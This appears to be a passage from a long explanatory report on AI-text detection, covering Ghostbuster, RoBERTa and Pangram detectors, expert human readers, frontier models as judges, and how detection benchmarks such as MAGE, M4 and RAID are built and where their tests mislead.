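RoBERTa has at least 125 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it processes the actual words. If it trains on news and stories, it can learn any pattern that happens to separate human from machine writing in those two domains. It might learn, for example, that exact share prices point to a Reuters journalist and that a moral at the end of a story points to ChatGPT. Student essays contain few share prices, so a rule about them would be useless or even harmful there. Ghostbuster's classifier has only one weight per feature, and it can't learn rules about share prices because its features contain no information about what the words mean.

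The choice of four scoring models probably also helps. A rare word has a low probability under the unigram model whoever writes it, so comparing davinci's probability with the unigram model's partly corrects for unusual subjects. Binoculars does the same with a second language model. Comparing davinci with the trigram model is a rough version of CPD's comparison of full and short context.

An experiment by Verma and colleagues supports this view. They replaced the features that the search had chosen with randomly chosen ones, and the F1 on unfamiliar domains was still 93 to 94, three or four points below the full Ghostbuster but well above RoBERTa's average of 85.1. Most of the advantage over RoBERTa therefore came from using combinations of token probabilities, and searching for the best combinations added comparatively little.

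A simple classifier is not enough by itself, though. The perplexity-only detector was even simpler, and it did worse than guessing in some domains. Only the part of Ghostbuster that learned from the labelled texts was small. The full system also relied on davinci, a far larger model than RoBERTa.

The evidence for better transfer is also thinner than the averages suggest. Ghostbuster led RoBERTa by 26.3 points on essays and 9.6 on news, but trailed by 0.4 on stories. If its lead on essays had been the same as on news, its average lead would have been about 6 points instead of 11.8. (The paper's text gives the average as 13.8, which does not match its scores.) With only three domains, one unusual result can shift the average a lot. However, RoBERTa's weakness was not due to chance. Shen and colleagues later found that a fine-tuned RoBERTa matched specialised detectors on familiar writing but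 failed on new domains.

### Ghostbuster in other researchers' hands

All of Ghostbuster's training texts from language models came from ChatGPT, which is closely related to its scoring models because OpenAI developed ChatGPT from GPT-3. Ghostbuster may therefore have had some of the advantage that zero-shot detectors have when the scoring model matches the generator. Its weaker performance on Claude's texts is consistent with this.

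Hans and colleagues found that Ghostbuster could not reliably detect text from LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. They concluded that it could really only detect ChatGPT. But their human texts came from other news sources and from medical abstracts, and LLaMA-2 continued the beginnings of existing texts instead of writing to an assignment. These differences from Ghostbuster's own tests may explain some of the failure.

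In *Learning to Rewrite*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) checked whether broader training would solve the problem. They retrained Ghostbuster on paragraphs from 21 domains, including finance, cooking and entertainment, along with machine versions from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3. They tested it on M4, whose texts come from different domains and generators and differ in length. Ghostbuster's AUROC fell by roughly half from its level on familiar data, leaving it no better than guessing.

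This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a simple classifier on probability features transfers well, but the experiment was unusually difficult. The training paragraphs averaged only 120 words, close to the length at which Ghostbuster begins to perform worse. The machine versions were also rewritten human paragraphs, and Verma and colleagues had warned that errors are more likely when a model modifies human writing. Even on familiar domains, the retrained Ghostbuster's AUROC was about 0.2 below that of Li and colleagues' own detector, which has a language model rewrite the text and measures how much the text changes.

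Other results from the same experiment support part of the original explanation. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to classify the texts directly. It had the highest AUROC of all the detectors compared on familiar data and the lowest on M4. When they cut the number of trainable parameters in their own detector from about 7 million to under 1 million, its score fell on familiar data and rose on M4. These results suggest that limiting how much a detector can learn from its training texts helps it transfer, but this was not enough for Ghostbuster when the domain, generator and length all changed together.

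### A detector without its scoring models

Nobody can now run Ghostbuster in its original form because OpenAI shut down two models it uses, ada and davinci, on 4 January 2024. Verma and colleagues presented the final paper at a conference five months later. OpenAI recommended babbage-002 and davinci-002 as replacements, but later scheduled them to shut down on 28 September 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which generated the ChatGPT texts, was due to shut down on 23 October 2026.

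The released datasets include the probabilities that ada and davinci gave to every token, so researchers can still repeat the original tests. Scoring a new essay requires other models, which would give different probabilities, so the feature search would have to be repeated and the weights refitted. Any detector that depends on a company's models has this problem, unlike zero-shot detectors with open scoring models, such as Binoculars.

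The recipe works with other models. Miralles, Martín and Camacho (2024), in *Team aida at PAN*, built a similar detector for a competition, using six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each token, they measured the gap between its log-probability and that of the model's most likely token. In the soup example, "cold" has a gap of 1 bit because "hot" was twice as likely. "Soup" has a gap of zero, even though its surprise is 3 bits, because no other token was more likely. The gap therefore leaves out the surprise that the writer couldn't have avoided by choosing a different token.

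For each model, they summarised these gaps with a few numbers, including the average, the standard deviation and the share of tokens with a gap near zero. They added counts of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees. The probability features mattered most. Using any one of the six models alone also gave good accuracy, so a detector of this kind need not depend on a particular model.

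Miralles and colleagues' detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on human and on machine texts) of 0.957 on the competition's training data, with different parts used in turn for testing. Binoculars scored 0.852, but the comparison favoured the trained detector because Binoculars had not learned from any of the competition's texts. The gap was smaller in the official test, where detectors had to say which of two texts was machine-written. Averaged over five measures, the trained detector scored about 0.975 and Binoculars about 0.965. The organisers also prepared nine altered versions of the test, for instance with texts from another domain. On these, the trained detector's scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.99, with a median of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for Binoculars.

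## How are detectors trained on examples, and how do they compare with expert readers?

Ghostbuster's classifier receives only a short list of numbers about each text. Most trained detectors instead give the text itself to a neural network, which learns from labelled examples which features distinguish machine writing from human writing. People who use chatbots a lot also learn to recognise machine writing, and the strongest general-purpose language models can now recognise it too.

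### From labelled texts to a detector

The training data are human and machine texts on the same subjects. The developer starts with a network already trained on language, such as RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in hidden words in a large collection of text. RoBERTa-large, the version with 355 million parameters, condenses a passage into 1,024 numbers. A classification layer then weights these numbers and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1, as Ghostbuster does with its features.

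Training also adjusts the network's own parameters, a process called fine-tuning, so the 1,024 numbers gradually come to describe whatever separates the human texts from the machine ones. Each training text adds a penalty of −log(score) if a machine wrote it and −log(1 − score) if a person did. A machine text with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11, while one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes change the network most.

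The last step is to choose a threshold on texts that the network did not train on. Pangram, a company that sells detectors, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on passages of up to 512 tokens for its EditLens project, which also measures AI editing. To separate fully human from fully machine-written texts, it picked the threshold with the highest F1 on held-out texts. A school that wants few false accusations would do better to set the threshold using only the scores of human-written texts. If it has 10,000 held-out human essays and accepts an FPR of 0.1%, it can rank them by score and put the threshold at the tenth-highest score.

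### What the network learns, and what it learns by accident

A fine-tuned network processes the words themselves, so it can learn the phrases, sentence patterns and names that a generator tends to use. A perplexity detector uses only token probabilities, so it can't distinguish two sentences with the same sequence of probabilities. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that 63% of the news and magazine articles they generated with GPT-4o, and 70% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, included a person named Emily or Sarah. Neither name is surprising in any one article, so a probability score would barely reflect this pattern.

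The network can learn differences between the human and machine texts, such as length, that may not hold elsewhere. Verma and colleagues therefore matched the lengths of their human and machine texts, as did a 2026 benchmark summarised in The Prompt Index's *Detecting the Machine*. If all the human texts are from before ChatGPT, the network could also learn to treat any mention of 2025 as a sign of machine writing.

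Testing on more texts from the same collection won't reveal these mistakes, because the accidental clue works on those texts too. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, note that existing detectors do well in internal tests but struggle in real-world settings, and the fine-tuned RoBERTa that Shen and colleagues tested had the same problem. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that commercial detectors clearly beat open-source ones, including one based on RoBERTa. A company can spend much more on collecting training texts, and Pangram has described how it chooses them.

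### How Pangram trains and builds its detector

Pangram's detector is now widely used. Substack, a newsletter platform, has partnered with the company to let readers scan posts, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026).

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes training a classifier on human texts and "mirrors", which a language model writes to closely match the content of a human text. Mirroring all of the tens of millions of human texts would have cost too much. It would also have helped little, because most examples are so easy that the classifier stops improving early in training.

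Pangram trained a first version on a small set and ran it on a large pool of human texts, so every text it flagged was a false positive. Pangram added these texts to the training set, along with a new AI-written mirror of each, and trained again. If the first version wrongly flags 1% of a million human texts, this method needs 10,000 mirrors instead of a million. Without mirrors, a network that saw only human examples of, say, stiff legal prose could learn to treat all stiff legal prose as human.

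This search for difficult human texts is called hard-negative mining. Epoch AI, a research group, lists it as a feature of Pangram 3.3.2, a version from May 2026, and notes that Pangram does not use perplexity.

Pangram 4 followed in July 2026. It is six times larger than its predecessor, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Pangram built it on an open language model that the company has not named. According to the company's description, summarised in *Pangram 4* (Utomo, 2026), training took four days on eight Nvidia H100 chips and used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additions to them.

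The RoBERTa detector has one classification layer, while Pangram 4 has three that affect its verdict. The first labels each token as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. The second assigns each window of up to 512 tokens to one of 15 levels of AI involvement, and the third estimates whether the window mixes human and machine writing. The program splits longer documents into overlapping windows and averages the predictions wherever two windows cover the same token.

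The program then looks for the most likely sequence of labels across the whole document, using a conditional random field, a model that takes neighbouring labels into account. Suppose three tokens in a row have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9 of being machine-written, and ignore the AI-assisted label. Judged separately, they would be labelled machine, human, machine, with a combined probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.49. But authorship rarely changes from one word to the next. If each change of label halves the score, the two changes in that sequence reduce it to 0.12. Labelling all three "machine" scores 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.32, so the program chooses that instead. Finally, it rounds the labels to whole sentences, in runs of about two sentences or more.

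A document counts as human if at least 90% of its characters have the human label, and as AI if at least 80% have the AI-generated label. Anything else is "mixed". Each passage also gets a score:

score = P(AI-generated) + ½ × P(AI-assisted)

A passage scores 0.5 if a person certainly wrote it and a model certainly polished it, but also if it is equally likely to be entirely human-written or entirely machine-written, so the score isn't the probability that a machine wrote the passage. The "high", "medium" or "low" confidence that comes with the label isn't a calibrated probability either.

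### Pangram's own error rates

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's own figures: a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.3396% and an AUROC of 0.9916. The false positive rate comes from 41 false flags on a million English web texts, and the miss rate from 1,766 misses among 519,993 English texts by 26 generators, as Utomo reports.

A detector that catches 99.66% of machine texts at an FPR of 0.0041% has an AUROC of at least 0.996, so the lower AUROC must come from different texts or a different score.

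Outside evidence supports Pangram's low false positive rate better than its low miss rate. In the study of web pages mentioned earlier, Pangram 4 wrongly flagged almost no human texts but missed 29% of the non-English machine texts. Pangram itself reports a miss rate of 1.24% across 18 languages, with Urdu the worst at 5.3%.

All these rates apply to ordinary prose. Pangram 4 needs at least 50 words, and the company warns that the detector makes more errors on source code, templated writing and lists of references. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that the company also excludes AI translations for the later Pangram 4.1.

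### Expert readers

Most people are poor at spotting machine text, but some are excellent. Russell and colleagues hired freelancers, all native English speakers, to judge articles of under 1,000 words. The human articles came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic. A language model wrote a counterpart to each one from its title, subtitle, length and publication name. The readers got no training and never learned which of their answers were right.

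Of the first five readers, four rarely used language models or didn't use them for writing. They caught 57% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human-written ones, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The fifth reader edited machine-written text every day and was almost always right. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with a similar background, who all did well on the same articles. On average, these five experts caught 93% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human-written ones.

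The experts then judged 300 articles in five batches of 60, with 30 machine-written articles in each batch. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article, a machine-written one that they took for human. It identified every machine-written article in the two batches where those articles had been disguised. The table gives the share of machine-written articles identified in the other three batches.

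| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Pangram (early 2025) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 97% | 87% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 97% | 77% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 93% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, asked for a verdict | 100% | 93% | 57% |

OpenAI released o1-pro during the study, so the last column shows results for a new kind of generator. Generator shift can affect experts too. One expert, whose failure was hidden by the vote, caught only 5 of the 30 o1-pro articles after taking contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Another, who had never used Claude, relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses and had an FPR of 30% on the Claude batch.

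Over all 300 articles, the individual experts had FPRs between 1.3% and 12%, averaging 5.6%. If five readers each had that average rate and made their mistakes independently, a majority would wrongly flag a human article only about once in 600. Real readers' mistakes overlap somewhat, but these five looked for different things; for instance, one checked whether quotations sounded natural, and another whether the details served a purpose. The majority vote wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, which is still compatible with a true FPR of up to about 2%.

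The readers explained each decision in a paragraph. Of these explanations, 53% mentioned vocabulary, with readers treating words such as "testament" and "crucial" as signs of a machine. Sentence structure came up in 36%, including lists of exactly three items and the pattern "it's not just this, it's this". About a quarter mentioned grammar, which is usually flawless in machine text, and nearly as many mentioned a lack of originality. In 22%, readers commented on quotations, for example because every supposed expert in an article spoke the same way. One small clue was that journalists repeat "says", while models tend to use "notes" or "explains".

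The less experienced readers also looked at vocabulary, but they treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. They also thought people write more grammatically than models, when the opposite is true. Even when experts mistook human writing for AI, it was often because of vocabulary, since journalists use "crucial" too.

All the human articles were professionally edited American journalism. An expert reader might do worse on student essays, which often have flat, formulaic conclusions whether a person or a model wrote them.

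### Frontier models as judges

Asking a chatbot who wrote a text did not work well in 2025. Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guide based on the experts' clues, and the best version caught 78% of the machine articles but wrongly flagged 10.7% of the human ones. In May 2026, the magazine Granta faced accusations that AI had written a prize-winning story it had published. Granta asked Claude about the story, and many people mocked the magazine for doing so. The author was later cleared.

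Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that the newest models are far better at the task. They gave each model one document and the same instructions, with no web access, tools or sample texts. The model had to list its observations, support each with an exact quotation, and weigh them. It then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the prose came from AI and how much of the ideas did. An estimate of at least 0.5 counted as "AI".

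One study tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026 on a sample of 860 documents. On prose, GPT-4o was 55% accurate, GPT-5.2 was 75% accurate, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate. Models with higher general capability scores were almost always more accurate (a correlation of 0.94).

Ten models also classified a full collection of 36,427 documents, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts, the same as Pangram 4.1. Among 9,687 English human texts, Gemini flagged one and Pangram flagged none. Desai and colleagues had removed human texts of doubtful origin, such as old web pages with AI-written summaries added later, so the remaining texts may be easier to classify than those found in practice. Pangram's miss rate of about 3% here is roughly nine times the rate the company reports for Pangram 4.

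One of Pangram's founders co-authored the study, which found that Pangram's customers have a cheaper alternative. The founder's involvement might be a reason to distrust the result if it favoured Pangram.

The models' training data could have included these public documents and their labels, so Desai and colleagues tested the models on 200 stories newer than that data. Accuracy fell by at most 3.4%.

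The models relied on much the same clues that earlier researchers had found. They treated hedged claims as signs of machine prose, a clearly stated theme or moral as a sign of machine ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. In one test, a person had used their own words to retell a fable whose ideas came from a model. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI, because of the stock plot and explicit moral, and the prose to a human, because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size".

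However, a model's explanation may not give the real cause of its verdict. In 9.5% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts cited a date in the text as evidence that it was written before language models existed. This reasoning fails when a model has rewritten an old human text. Among AI-written texts based on human ideas, Opus 5.5 classified the prose correctly 35% of the time when its explanation used this reasoning and 80% of the time otherwise. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, its verdicts changed no more often than when it judged the same text twice. Perhaps it mentions the date mainly when other features already make the text look human.

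### Costs, explanations and retraining

The table compares the three approaches. The readers judged different and older texts, so their accuracy is not directly comparable with the rest.

| | Pangram 4.1 | Frontier model | Five expert readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine texts caught | 97% | 97% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 149 of 150 |
| Human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 9,687 | 1 of 9,687 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 0 of 150 |
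| Cost per 1,000 texts | $376 | $27 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | $10,000 |
| Explanation | Labels for each passage | Quotations and reasons | Quotations and reasons |
| Adapting to new generators | The company retrains it | The user switches to a newer model | The readers need experience with them |

The costs for the two programs are for texts averaging 751 words. The readers earned $2 each per article, so a panel of five costs $10 a text. That is too expensive for checking every essay in a school, but $10 is little compared with the harm of a false accusation. Of the three, only the panel can also answer a student's questions about its reasons with some claim to know them. Pangram can show which paragraphs it labelled as AI-generated, but not why.

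Trained detectors depend most directly on recent examples of model text. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that shortly after GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, Pangram 3.2 labelled 66% of the model's scientific abstracts as fully human. Pangram made no mistakes on the human abstracts, so a user who checked only for false accusations would have missed the problem. Pangram acknowledged the problem in May, when it released version 3.3 to catch more text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models. Version 3.3.2 did much better on GPT-5.4.

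Retraining also makes old test results harder to interpret. Pangram 3.3 classified all 300 articles from the expert-reader study correctly, but Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) caution in *Pangram 3.3* against relying on public benchmarks to measure current performance, because developers can easily train on them.

Frontier models need no labelled examples to detect machine-written text. Desai and colleagues suspect that they learn to recognise it because so much of the web they train on is now machine-written. What they learn can go out of date. On 1,000 news articles published after all the models were released, the frontier models gave the same label as Pangram 4.1 for 93% to 98% of the articles, and flagged as machine-written between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram labelled human. Some of those flags may be correct, since nobody has confirmed who wrote the articles.

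## How are detection benchmarks built, and what does each one test?

Researchers compare detectors using benchmarks, which are collections of human texts and machine-written counterparts, with rules about which texts a detector may train on. Most benchmarks are built in much the same way, and any step can leave an accidental clue for a trained detector to learn.

### From a human document to a test set

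The human texts usually date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because later ones may be partly machine-written. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used only texts published before 2022. But language models have probably trained on many of these older texts. *MAGE* (2023) warns that the human texts in its benchmark come from well-known datasets and that detectors may perform differently on writing no model has seen.

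Researchers then turn each document into a prompt, so that the machine text covers the same subject. For a news article the prompt may be the headline, and for a forum answer it is the question. If every prompt has the same form, the benchmark tests only one way of using a model. MAGE prompted OpenAI models in three ways: with the first 30 words of the human text to continue, with a topic such as a headline, or with a topic plus the source, such as BBC News. A detector trained without OpenAI text did worst on text from the third kind of prompt.

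Machine-generated counterparts often differ in length from the human texts. *TuringBench* (Uchendu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset built from news articles, in which human texts average 233 words and those by FAIR_wmt20, a Facebook model, average 101. If both sets of lengths are roughly normally distributed, a program that flags every text under 154 words as machine-written would classify about 97% of these texts correctly by length alone. Uchendu and colleagues trained detectors on whole articles but cut every test article in half, which would defeat this particular rule because nearly all the human articles would then fall below 154 words too.

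Verma and colleagues controlled for length in the Ghostbuster data. Dugan and colleagues left length out of their prompts for RAID because setting a length makes the machine texts less like what people actually get from a chatbot.

Cleaning a benchmark's texts should remove traces of where they came from. *M4GT-Bench* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) reports rows of commas in human texts from the website WikiHow, reference numbers in Wikipedia articles, and stray line breaks in scientific abstracts copied from PDFs. A detector could learn that a row of commas means a human author. The people who tried to sort these texts by hand used such clues, for instance treating blank lines at the start as a sign of human writing. Machine texts can contain similar clues, and the model BLOOMz sometimes ended its texts with a string of "YES" or "NO". For their benchmark of machine-written books, Shetty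 and colleagues cut 1,500 tokens from both ends of every book, where titles, names and dates tend to appear.

Benchmark builders then split the texts into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as the threshold, and a test set. If the split is random, texts on the same subject can end up in different sets, and the detector may recognise the subject rather than signs of machine writing. Uchendu and colleagues kept all the articles written from one headline in the same set. IntelLabs, a benchmark of peer reviews, is split by paper because each paper has several reviews.

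A random split tests a detector only on familiar kinds of text, so many benchmarks also hold out a whole domain or generator. In M4GT-Bench, a RoBERTa detector was 99.3% accurate on a random split, but its accuracy fell to 79.4% when Wang and colleagues trained it without GPT-4's texts and then tested it on those texts and human ones. The detector caught every GPT-4 text but wrongly flagged about 41% of the human texts, which reduced its precision to 70.8%. The drop in accuracy is therefore not evidence that GPT-4's writing is hard to recognise.

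Removing one of several generators from the training data is very unlikely to have caused that. A likelier explanation is that the human texts in this test came from an extra batch, which Wang and colleagues added and cleaned separately. The test was supposed to change only the generator, but it seems to have changed the human writing as well.

### What each dataset added

TuringBench came first, in 2021. It has about 10,000 human news articles, mostly on politics, and machine-written counterparts from 19 generators, from GPT-1 to GPT-3. It also introduced a shared attribution task. The human-or-machine part has 19 separate tests, each pairing human texts with texts from one generator. A high score therefore shows that a detector can recognise political news from a single model it has trained on. This is much easier than a teacher's task, because a teacher doesn't usually know which model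 a student might have used.

Its successor, *OpenTuringBench* (2025), added tests on new domains and new generators, but scores on the new-domain test may be misleading. A detector that used only entropy, which is nearly useless by itself, had an F1 of 0.999 on that test. On texts from a new generator, its recall was 0.999 but its precision was 0.516, so it was flagging almost everything. All 12 detectors had a precision of 0.999 on the new domains, even those that missed over 40% of the machine texts. The simplest explanation is that the new-domain test contains almost no human writing, in which case a program that flags everything would get a nearly perfect score.

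HC3 followed in January 2023, within two months of ChatGPT's release. In *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took questions that people had already answered, used automation tools to enter them into ChatGPT's website, and collected the replies. HC3 covers English and Chinese, and subjects such as medicine, finance and law. On general-knowledge questions in English, people averaged 35 words and ChatGPT 132. On Chinese legal questions, the averages were 29 and 144. Human answers also contained slang and jokes, while ChatGPT's were formal. A detector can do very well on HC3 by learning these obvious differences, but none of them would help it classify a student essay of a set length.

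*M4* (2023) covers several generators, several domains and seven languages. M4GT-Bench added German, Italian, student essays, GPT-4 and a task of finding where a text switches from human to machine writing. The languages are not well balanced. Wu and colleagues note that most of M4's non-English texts come from a single domain per language and that the generators also vary between languages. When Wang and colleagues held out one language at a time, accuracy was 92.2% for Arabic and 52.7% for Bulgarian, where the detector flagged nearly every text as machine-written. The Bulgarian texts come from a collection of true and fake news and the Arabic ones mostly from Wikipedia, so the gap can't be attributed to language alone.

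MAGE, from the same month as M4, covers only English but includes 27 generators and ten domains. More recent benchmarks tend to focus on a particular use or kind of shift. IntelLabs, from 2025, contains reviews of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, and its standard tests use false positive rates of 0.1% to 1%, as low as an accusation against a reviewer would require. Shen and colleagues trained a plain RoBERTa on part of it, and the detector caught all of GPT-4o's reviews at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This is good news for anyone checking similar reviews, but it also means the benchmark can no longer be used to rank good detectors.

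MIRAGE, also from 2025, has 188,000 test texts but only 1,000 training texts. The training texts are 500 human passages and the same passages polished by GPT-3.5. The test texts come from 17 generators, which wrote passages from scratch or polished or rewrote existing ones. A high score is evidence that a detector has learned something more general than the patterns in GPT-3.5's writing.

FAID adds a third label, for texts that a person and a model wrote together. Detectors train on student theses and paper abstracts, and separate tests cover new generators, a new domain (essays from IELTS, an English exam) and both at once. FAID's own detector was 95.6% accurate on familiar texts and 93.3% with new generators, but only 62.8% on the exam essays, so the first two results are a poor guide to how well it would work in a language school.

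DetectRL-X, from May 2026, uses the same six domains and four generators in all eight of its languages, which corrects M4's imbalance. Wu and colleagues ran 12 detectors through eight kinds of test, including new domains, generators, languages and text lengths. They report macro-F1 at the best threshold and at a threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate.

On a test set that is half human, a program that flags nothing has an F1 of 67% for human texts and 0% for machine texts, so its macro-F1 is 33%. At the stricter threshold, on familiar kinds of text, Fast-DetectGPT scored 42% and Binoculars 60%, which are 9 and 27 points above that baseline. The threshold is set on the training data, so domain shift can push the real false positive rate well above 1%. Qwen-Max made all the AI-edited texts, so a detector that recognises them may have learned Qwen-Max's style of editing rather than AI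 editing in general.

The table lists these datasets with RAID and the two book benchmarks, GhostWriteBench, which Shetty and colleagues built, and MultiGhostBench by Greco and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Size | Domains | Generators | Languages | Held out for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuringBench (2021) | 168,612 articles | News | 19 | English | New articles only |
| HC3 (2023) | 125,230 answers | 5 English and 7 Chinese question sets | ChatGPT | 2 | No second generator to hold out |
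| M4 (2023) | 122,000 to 245,000 texts (counts differ) | Several, including Wikipedia, news and peer reviews | 6 | 7 | Domain, generator, language |
| MAGE (2023) | 447,674 texts | 10 | 27, plus GPT-4 in one test | English | Domain, generator, both |
| M4GT-Bench (2024) | About 218,000 texts in the human-or-machine task | 6 | 9 | 9 | Domain, generator, language |
| RAID (2024) | 6,287,820 texts, mostly altered copies | 8 | 11 | English | 10% of the data, with secret labels |
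| IntelLabs (2025) | Reviews of about 7,400 papers | Peer reviews | 5 | English | 2 of the generators |
| MIRAGE (2025) | 1,000 training and 188,000 test texts | 5 | 17 | English | All generators but GPT-3.5 |
| FAID, English part (2026) | 61,000 training and 13,000 test texts | 2, plus exam essays | 4 families, plus 3 | English | Domain, generator, both |
| GhostWriteBench (2026) | 325 books | Fiction and non-fiction | 10 | English | Genre, generator |
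| DetectRL-X (2026) | 3,456,000 texts | 6 | 4 | 8 | Domain, generator, language |
| MultiGhostBench (2026) | 928 books | Fiction and non-fiction | 5 | 6 | Genre, generator, language |

### MAGE from construction to held-out tests

MAGE takes its human texts from ten existing datasets, starting with about 1,000 from each. They include arguments from Reddit, Yelp reviews, BBC news, short stories, Wikipedia paragraphs and scientific abstracts. The 27 generators belong to seven families and range from the tiny FLAN-T5-small to GPT-3.5. Every generator continued the first 30 words of each human text, and the three OpenAI models also wrote from two kinds of topic prompt where a dataset had topics. For 1,000 BBC articles, that makes 27,000 continuations and 6,000 texts from topic prompts (3 models × 2 prompts × 1,000 articles). Filtering reduced this total from 33,000 to 32,930.

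MAGE's initial collection had up to 33 machine texts for each human one, so its developers added more human texts from the same sources. They also standardised punctuation, removed line breaks and dropped very long or very short texts. The resulting human texts averaged 232 words and the machine texts 280. The developers put 80% of the texts in the training set and 10% each in the validation and test sets. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), which used MAGE to train its own detectors, reports that machine text makes up 71% of the training set but 49% of the test set.

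The paper defines eight tests of increasing difficulty, the last of which uses altered texts. The best detector was a fine-tuned Longformer, a model related to RoBERTa that accepts up to 4,096 tokens. The table shows its results on five of the tests, with a second result for the fifth test listed, using an adjusted threshold.

| Test | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
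| One domain, one generator, both familiar | 2.7% | 95.9% | 0.99 |
| All domains and generators, all familiar | 17.2% | 98.3% | 0.99 |
| Unfamiliar family of generators | 16.7% | 89.9% | 0.95 |
| Unfamiliar domain | 62.0% | 98.8% | 0.93 |
| Four new domains and GPT-4 | 47.5% | 99.1% | 0.94 |
| The same, with an adjusted threshold | 11.2% | 84.1% | 0.94 |

The generator test leaves out a whole family of models at a time, such as all nine versions of Meta's OPT, because a detector trained on some versions could learn to recognise the others. The domain test trains the detector on nine datasets and tests it on the tenth. In this test, the detector mistook 62% of human texts for machine text. Training on more machine text than human text isn't the main reason for the false positives. When the developers trained on equal numbers of each, the false positive rate on familiar texts only fell from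 17.2% to 14.6%, and the detector was still biased towards labelling text as machine-written.

The AUROC stayed above 0.9 throughout, so the problem was the threshold, which did not carry over. MAGE's developers chose a new threshold using 0.1% of the texts from each held-out domain (four texts for the Reddit arguments), averaged the thresholds across the ten detectors they had trained, and applied that average everywhere. On unfamiliar domains, this cut the false positive rate from 62% to 17%, but it also lowered the share of machine texts caught from 99% to 81%.

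According to the paper's abstract, the detector can identify 86.54% of texts written by a new model in new domains. That figure averages the detector's accuracy on GPT-4's texts (84.1%) and on human texts (88.8%), both from the last row of the table. In a school where 100 of 1,000 essays are ghostwritten, those rates would produce 84 correct flags and about 101 false ones. With the false positive rate held at 1%, Shen and colleagues' RoBERTa detector caught 80% of MAGE's machine texts when its training data covered every domain, and an average of 59% when the domain was new.

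A good result on MAGE is evidence that a detector can handle text from many generators at once. It is weaker evidence that the detector can catch ghostwriting, because 24 of the 27 generators only continued an opening written by someone else, and most students don't use chatbots that way.

### Old generators, public test sets and weak baselines

Researchers keep using benchmarks long after their generators have gone out of use. *MD-ProTector*, a detector from August 2026, was tested on MAGE, M4 and RAID, whose newest generators date from 2023. *DeBERTa-ConPara*, from October 2026, also uses MAGE and describes its conditions as resembling practical deployment, which was true in 2023 but no longer is. Shen and colleagues found evidence of MAGE's age when they tested a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2. Its AUROC on MAGE was 0.725, higher than that of any detector they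 trained on other, newer benchmarks. They attribute this to the similarity between GPT-2 and some of MAGE's generators.

The human-written text in a benchmark goes out of date more slowly than the machine-generated text. A detector that flags Yelp reviews from 2015 as machine-written is wrong whichever models are current. An old benchmark can therefore still reveal a high false positive rate, but it can't show that a detector catches the text people generate now.

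The usual remedy for an ageing benchmark is a new release. *DetectRL* (2024) came with a framework for quickly building updated versions, and DetectRL-X followed 19 months later. But by then none of DetectRL-X's four generators was the latest model, and Wu and colleagues list ageing among its limitations. New releases also make it harder to compare scores over time. If a detector scores lower on DetectRL-X than an older one did on DetectRL, the reason may be harder texts rather than a worse detector.

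A different problem with public test sets is that developers can unintentionally tune their detectors to them. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a detector, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 texts. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best one will score about 91.8% by luck, and the team will publish that version.

Dugan and colleagues keep the labels of 10% of RAID secret. Developers submit their detector's scores for those texts, which a program compares with the hidden labels. The public ranking also separates detectors whose developers report training on RAID from the rest, though this relies on developers being honest. Uchendu and colleagues ask developers for their code or trained model and run the TuringBench tests themselves. This prevents developers from misreporting results, but the datasets are public, so a detector may still have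 been trained on them. A hidden test set with the same domains and generators as the public part also doesn't measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar text. For example, a detector fitted closely to RAID's 11 generators would do well on the secret 10% too.

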